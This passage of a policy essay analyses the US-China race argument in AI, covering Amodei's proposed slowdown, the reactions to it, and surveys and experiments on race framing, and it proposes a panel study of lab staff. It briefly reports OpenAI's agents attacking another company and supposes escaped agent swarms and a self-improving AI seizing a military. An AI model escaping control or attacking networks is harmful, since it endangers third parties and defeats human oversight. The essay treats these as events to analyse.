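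Bauschard, who accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, found this "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in model benchmarks, cyber defence, robotics and the use of AI in factories. Even with a better model, someone still has to mine the minerals for drones, make the components, train the crews and ship the aircraft to where the fighting is. These objections are strong, and they weaken the rule more than Bauschard says. If drones depend mostly on factories, a few months' delay in American models would have little effect on who has better drones, and the democracies could safely slow down for longer than the rule allows.

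Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape all human control when he writes about safety, but treating it as an obedient weapon of the state when he writes about China. This seems unfair to the passage, in which Amodei allows that Chinese AI might either go out of control or stay under control and serve the party. The criticism is fairer when applied to what he says about American AI in the same sentence. He credits US companies with "carefully preventing" risks that he says in the rest of the essay they are not yet managing, even though the accident that alarmed him happened at an American lab.

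Beijing reacted with hostility to Amodei's essay. China's commerce ministry took it as more evidence that Washington was after "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The Global Times published criticism from three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, called the proposal hostile and groundless. He said Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. The same report, reprinted by People's Daily as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed Amodei's position to commercial motives. Another of the researchers noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

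American critics and Chinese state media each addressed only half of the plan, which would both slow American development and restrict China's access to chips. Xiang's complaint is partisan, but he identifies a real difficulty. Amodei's third step needs Beijing's agreement, and the export controls that make the second step feasible give Beijing reasons to refuse. Amodei would answer that China has more reason to negotiate when it is losing. That may be true of a government that expects to be treated decently afterwards, but Amodei tells Chinese readers in the essay that their country must not be allowed to lead.

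Some American critics agreed with Beijing about the tone. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) mocked Amodei for telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" and argued that Amodei was agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. Shultz still thought Amodei was better on regulation and safety than his rivals.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

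Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States later that September, and Altman was reportedly due to attend the dinner. People hoping for Amodei's third step could see from the visit whether the two governments would discuss the speed of AI development at all.

The result on AI seems to have been modest. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. In October, Bessent still described a system of mutual warnings as something the United States would propose, so the hotline was probably not yet working.

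If a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Beijing might well mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call on a hotline could prevent retaliation. But a hotline is for use after something has gone wrong. Neither government would learn from it how fast the other is training models, and it wouldn't limit anyone, so it isn't one of the tools the July signatories asked for to control the pace of frontier AI development.

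The administration was less hostile to domestic AI oversight than Trump's posts suggest. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The White House could accept evaluators without accepting a slowdown, and Altman held roughly the same position.

### Whether the argument has lost its hold

The events of these five months suggest that mentioning China isn't enough to end the discussion, but they don't show that the race argument has stopped working on the people who build AI. More than a thousand of them publicly asked for a way to slow down, and their two leading employers agreed. Amodei had said early in 2025 that opponents of regulation were "absolutely correct" about China jumping ahead, but by the end of 2026 he wanted the government to be able to stop a training run.

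But almost everyone who argued for slowing down did so within the race argument. They disagreed about how much time America has, but most accepted that China should determine it. The letter accepts that no country can slow down alone. Amodei would slow down only as far as America's lead allows, and promises that America will keep that lead. Mowshowitz defends pacing by saying that the American advantage is big enough to allow it. Even Lifland, who would pause AI research as soon as possible, would resume it if negotiations failed and Beijing were determined to race. Bauschard wants the United States to "pace" China.

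This second interpretation fits the evidence better. In 2025 the China argument was a reason not to slow down, and in 2026 it became a way to work out how much slowing was permissible. The argument has lost influence, because safety staff can now ask for a few months of caution, which are better than none, without contradicting their chief executive. But it still limits anyone who thinks a few months won't be enough. They have to argue that China would slow down too, that Beijing would sign an agreement, or that losing the lead would be better than losing control of AI. The last of these views still has very little support at American labs.

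Some people may talk about the lead because it persuades Washington, rather than because it governs what they think. Officials who worry about China will listen to a plan that promises to keep America ahead. A signatory who privately cared only about misalignment would therefore have had good reason to support the same letter and essay. No one can tell from public statements whether such support was strategic or reflected sincere agreement with the rule.

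A strong Chinese release would help distinguish them. If a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou matched the best American models, the rule would leave no time for safety. Amodei would have to drop either the waiting period or the rule, and the signatories would have to decide whether they had wanted a slowdown because it was safe to slow down or because they thought it was necessary.

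## What surveys and experiments can show

Proving that the race framing changed what a lab employee did would require knowing what the same person would have done without hearing it, which nobody can observe. Experimenters instead choose at random who hears an argument. The people who hear it and those who don't are then alike on average, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the argument.

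An experiment to settle whether the race argument influences safety researchers would need to test it on safety-motivated staff at frontier labs and record both what they said and what they did afterwards. No published study seems to have done this. The main experiment on the race framing recorded the opinions of ordinary Americans, and the surveys whose respondents most resemble lab staff did not test the framing.

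### Four messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment that YouGov ran with 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. One group read nothing more. A second read that America should invest much more to stay ahead, along with a leaked government memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. A third read that a race could cause catastrophic accidents, with a quotation from Elon Musk about a third world war. The fourth read the same warning, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who thought researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

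Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether America should invest more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | People | Agreed on more military AI | Agreed on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| Danger of war (Musk) | 493 | 46% | 50% |
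| Danger of war (Hawking) | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The message about staying ahead of China did not significantly change either answer. Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe report it as a 27 per cent fall in agreement with military investment, which corresponds to a fall in the average score from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

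Even this effect may be due to chance. The fourth group read the same paragraph about accidents and escalation, and its support for military investment hardly changed. Testing three messages on two questions also gave six chances to find an effect. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one result looked statistically significant.

The race framing may still have an effect that the experiment did not test, since the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment measured only the effect of adding more arguments to that framing. With groups of about 500, it also could not reliably detect an average shift of less than about 0.15 points, which is the shift that would result if 15 in every 100 people moved one step, for example from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree".

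Support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (a correlation of −0.05), so people didn't treat the two policies as alternatives. A lab employee might likewise want both an American lead and an agreement with Beijing, so researchers would have to ask about each.

### Experiments since 2025

A Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 came closer to testing "if we don't, they will". It found that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Axios covered the poll in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), but the question was about other nations in general.

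The 14-point rise is far larger than any effect Zhang and Dafoe found, but the two results measure different things. Gallup changed the situation people were asked to imagine, whereas Zhang and Dafoe gave people arguments about a fixed situation. Wanting a weapon only if an enemy has it is reasonable, and it is how a player in a trust game behaves.

That reading fits a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. After reading arguments for and against, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. In 2024, 81 per cent did. Many Americans would therefore probably support matching a rival's weapons but prefer that neither side built them.

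The few experiments on whether a frightening picture of China makes people give up on cooperation over AI are tiny, and they don't show that it does. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of 42 readers of the LessWrong forum imagined being a US president whose advisers wanted to attack China. In the scenario, a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself and was about to take control of the country's military. Readers who saw the scenario put the chance of a joint pause in AI development within a century at 19 per cent on average, compared with 13 per cent among those who didn't. They also gave mutual inspections a higher chance, 28 per cent compared with 23 per cent.

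Expecting cooperation is different from supporting it, and a sample of 42 forum readers is too small to show much. A similar scenario had no significant effect on support for cooperation among 40 Americans. Ninety per cent of the conservatives and 20 per cent of the liberals authorised the strike, but the two groups supported cooperation about equally. Nobody in either experiment had to choose between a cautious and a fast way of building AI, as lab staff do.

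### What the public would give up to stay ahead

Opinion polls show how far people who have heard the framing for years accept its conclusion, but they can't show what effect the framing has on anyone. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven per cent gave it a 10, and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost the same, at 38 and 72 per cent. But RAND did not ask what people would sacrifice for leadership, and people can call something important without being willing to sacrifice anything for it.

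Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and most preferred stricter rules for AI even if the lead might pass to China. More Republicans supported strict rules than opposed them. In an earlier survey of 2,299 voters, in March 2025, majorities wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, but majorities also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

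Other polls show the same ranking. Balara (2025) reports that when Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, two in ten chose speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that when Gallup asked a similar question without mentioning China, 9 per cent chose speed and 80 per cent chose to keep safety rules.

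Support for speed was twice as high in the poll that mentioned China, but the mention may not explain the whole difference. Fox News polled registered voters, while Gallup polled all adults, 11 per cent of whom were unsure, and the questions differ in other ways. To isolate the effect, a pollster would have to ask the whole sample the same question but mention China to only a random half. This experiment would be inexpensive and would fill an obvious gap.

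People outside the United States also prefer safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including China, in which people chose between hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features. In every country they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and on average they preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese citizens don't set Chinese policy, so these results are weak evidence of what agreements Beijing would sign.

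None of these polls covers lab staff, but they suggest that most of the public would support an employee who publicly called for caution even if it reduced the American lead. Someone who stays quiet for fear of seeming disloyal may be overestimating how many people would see them that way, although a hostile president or employer can do a lot of harm without majority support.

### What researchers have been asked

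Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They invited 3,030 people who had papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 problems, on a scale from 0 to 3. "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" came last, with an average of 1.77. The public had given it an average of 2.52 the year before.

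Zhang and colleagues warn that some researchers may have thought the risks were real but that companies and governments couldn't manage them. The item the public rated was also more alarming. It was about the escalation of an "arms race", and its description mentioned nuclear weapons. A researcher who badly wanted to beat China could have given the researchers' item a low score because they saw the competition as necessary. So the survey covers China, but the answers don't show who accepts the race argument.

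The survey's questions about conduct are more useful. Asked what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in public. These are only intentions, and the sample covers machine-learning researchers in general rather than safety staff. But the question could easily become an experiment if half the respondents were told that the organisation had made its decision because China was building such weapons. If fewer people in that half than in the other half said they would resign, the framing would have changed at least their intentions.

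In 2024, about 125 people working on alignment answered a survey advertised on online forums, and each earned a $40 donation to charity. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but many were at nonprofits and universities. More than 60 per cent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most also thought that capabilities and alignment research were compatible, though they expected their colleagues to disagree.

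The main results aren't about China, but they are relevant to the race argument. Someone who thinks capabilities work is compatible with alignment can take a capabilities job without using a rival to justify it, and an outsider might wrongly attribute that choice to the race argument. Respondents also misjudged what their colleagues think. If lab staff make the same mistake about their colleagues' views on racing China, they might keep quiet even when most of the lab agrees with them.

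One critic thought the people who had time for such a survey were probably junior. The organisers replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Even so, 125 volunteers can't be treated as representative of the safety staff at the frontier labs.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger sample, 4,260 AI researchers whom a team at University College London surveyed in June and July 2024. Asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent.

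Only 7.6 per cent of those invited responded, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Most were neither lab employees nor especially frightened of losing control of AI. The question about their worries didn't mention China. The result shows that safety-motivated staff are unusual among AI researchers, which is a reason to study them separately.

All three surveys took place before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and long before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in 2026, so they can't show whether or how those events changed researchers' opinions about racing China.

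### Why causes are hard to separate

Even a yearly survey of every safety researcher at every lab could mislead. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers at a lab accept the race argument and 60 reject it. If 20 of the sceptics resign and nobody replaces them, the next survey would show acceptance rising from 40 to 50 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind. The only good way to tell this selection effect from persuasion is to question the same people repeatedly, including those who leave.

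Employees' shares also make survey results harder to interpret. Employees who have been at a lab longest have probably heard the race argument most often, and they may also own the most shares. If they are the most in favor of moving fast, either fact could explain it. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public offers a partial test. Companies usually bar staff from selling for some months after a listing, so a researcher could survey the same employees before and after they are free to sell. If their belief in the race argument weakened after they sold their shares, their financial stake had probably been supporting it.

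Competition between companies is easier to deal with, at least in a questionnaire. A researcher who says "we can't slow down" may be thinking of OpenAI, DeepSeek or both, so interviewers should ask about each rival separately. They could ask whether the person would support a slowdown that bound every American lab but no Chinese one, and then one that bound every lab except their closest American competitor. Someone who accepts only the first is worried about American competitors, even if they cite China as the reason.

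People also don't always know why they did something. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen. People presumably think harder about choosing a career than about choosing a photograph, but an employee who explains in 2026 why they joined a lab in 2023 may still sincerely give a reason they thought of later.

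### Persuasion or excuse

An employee who cites China when agreeing to speed up a model may have found the argument convincing, or may have wanted to do the work anyway. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues think some people who promote the story of a race to superintelligence probably believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. Someone may also sincerely believe the argument because believing it is comfortable, as Zarkesh came to suspect of people at Anthropic.

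Better evidence about China should influence the behaviour of researchers who were persuaded by the race argument, but it will do little to change the behaviour of those who needed an excuse, because they can find another.

One sign that the size of the US lead shapes researchers' views on slowing down is that those views change when estimates of the lead change. Suppose a researcher says in January that their lab can't slow down because China is only three months behind, and in June new evidence puts the gap at 18 months. If the short lead was really the reason, they should now be readier to slow down. If they reply that such a large lead is too valuable to waste, no estimate would have made them favour a slowdown.

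This test can be unfair. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to start soon has a coherent reason to try to extend a large lead, and someone who mainly fears a careless American rival has no reason to care about the gap with China. The interviewer should ask in January which rival matters and how large a lead would be enough. People who name a figure in advance have made a prediction about themselves that others can check.

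How important Americans think it is to lead in AI seems to depend more on party loyalty or general attitudes to national power than on who they believe is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults that June, in which 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI, 12 per cent thought America was, and 33 per cent weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 per cent against 30), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 per cent against 54).

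RAND similarly found that people who were more familiar with AI were no more or less worried about China leading in it. Lab staff know far more about the lead than the public does, so they may respond more to evidence about it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Another sign is whether someone accepts the argument's inconvenient conclusions. An Anthropic researcher who mainly wants America to beat China should be nearly as pleased if OpenAI reaches AGI first, provided they think OpenAI is about as careful as Anthropic. They should also accept tighter security even when it makes their own work slower and more annoying. Few people live up to all their beliefs, so one lapse proves little. But if a person cites China only when it favours what their team already wanted to do, they are probably using the argument as an excuse.

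Researchers could also test how staff judge evidence. They could show two groups the same study of the gap between American and Chinese models, changing only the invented result, so that one group reads that the gap is large and the other that it is small. Each group would then rate the study's methods. People looking for the truth should rate the methods about the same either way. If staff who favour speed found many more faults when the gap was large, they would be defending a view they already held. The researchers would need to tell participants clearly that the results were invented, so that nobody left with a false belief about China.

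### A study of lab staff

A university team with no funding from AI companies could run a much better study than any of these. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ about 16,000 people, according to Andrew Trask's estimates of how many staff had signed the July 2026 letter. If lab staff responded at the same rate as the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues contacted, about 1,200 would take part. If half of them were safety-motivated, the study would include about 600 such people.

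Participants would answer the first questionnaire before seeing any message about a race. It would ask why they took their jobs, which team they were on, roughly how much of their wealth was in company shares, and how far ahead they thought America was. It would also ask which rival worried them and how large a lead would make them willing to slow down.

The team would then randomly divide the safety-motivated staff into two groups of 300. One group would read a published case for racing China, and the other would read an equally long article about AI progress that mentioned no rival. Before the reading, the team would tell half of each group that American models are six to nine months ahead, and the other half that America has about nine times as much compute. Both statements fit current estimates, so this part of the experiment would need no deception. It would test whether people's views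 depend on how large the lead looks.

The source of the message may matter as much as its content. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025) describes an experiment that showed Americans real warnings about China from either Trump or Biden, chosen at random. A later round of the lab study could similarly vary the speaker among a chief executive, an official and a respected colleague. This would help show whether staff respond to the argument or to the person making it.

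To measure behavior, the questionnaire could end with a link to a real public letter in favor of a slowdown even if China doesn't join. Each group would get a different link so that the team could count visits by group without identifying the visitors. Every three months for two years, the same people would report whether they had changed teams or employers, signed anything, or objected to a release. They would identify themselves only by a code they had invented, because a list of named researchers with doubts about their employer would be dangerous if it leaked.

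A study of 600 people could detect a large effect but not a small one. If 10 per cent of the group that read nothing about China signed a letter, the study would probably detect a fall to 4 per cent among those who read the case for racing. It would probably miss a fall to 7 per cent, even though the framing would have put off nearly a third of the people who would otherwise have signed.

Measuring silence requires a different method, because people may not admit to it even anonymously. In a list experiment, half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "I have held back a safety concern because I thought raising it would help China." If the first half report 1.8 true statements on average and the second half report 2.0, about 20 per cent have held back a concern for this reason, and no one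 has had to admit it individually. With all 1,200 staff taking part, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. An estimate of 20 per cent would still rule out that most staff are quiet for this reason, or that hardly anyone is.

The most serious weakness is that everyone in the study would have heard the race argument many times before. One more article is unlikely to change a career, so a finding of no effect would not show that years of earlier essays, speeches and staff meetings had no influence. Colleagues would also discuss what they had read, which would make the two groups more alike. People who quit might stop answering, and their answers matter most. Paying participants for every round, including after they quit, would help.

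A strong Chinese model release would test Amodei's rule, and a panel survey could also measure how staff responded. The team could question staff again within days and compare their answers with the lead they had earlier said would let them slow down. It could then track who changed jobs or stopped supporting a slowdown over the next year. The team would have to recruit the panel before the release, because afterwards people would already know which answer suited them.
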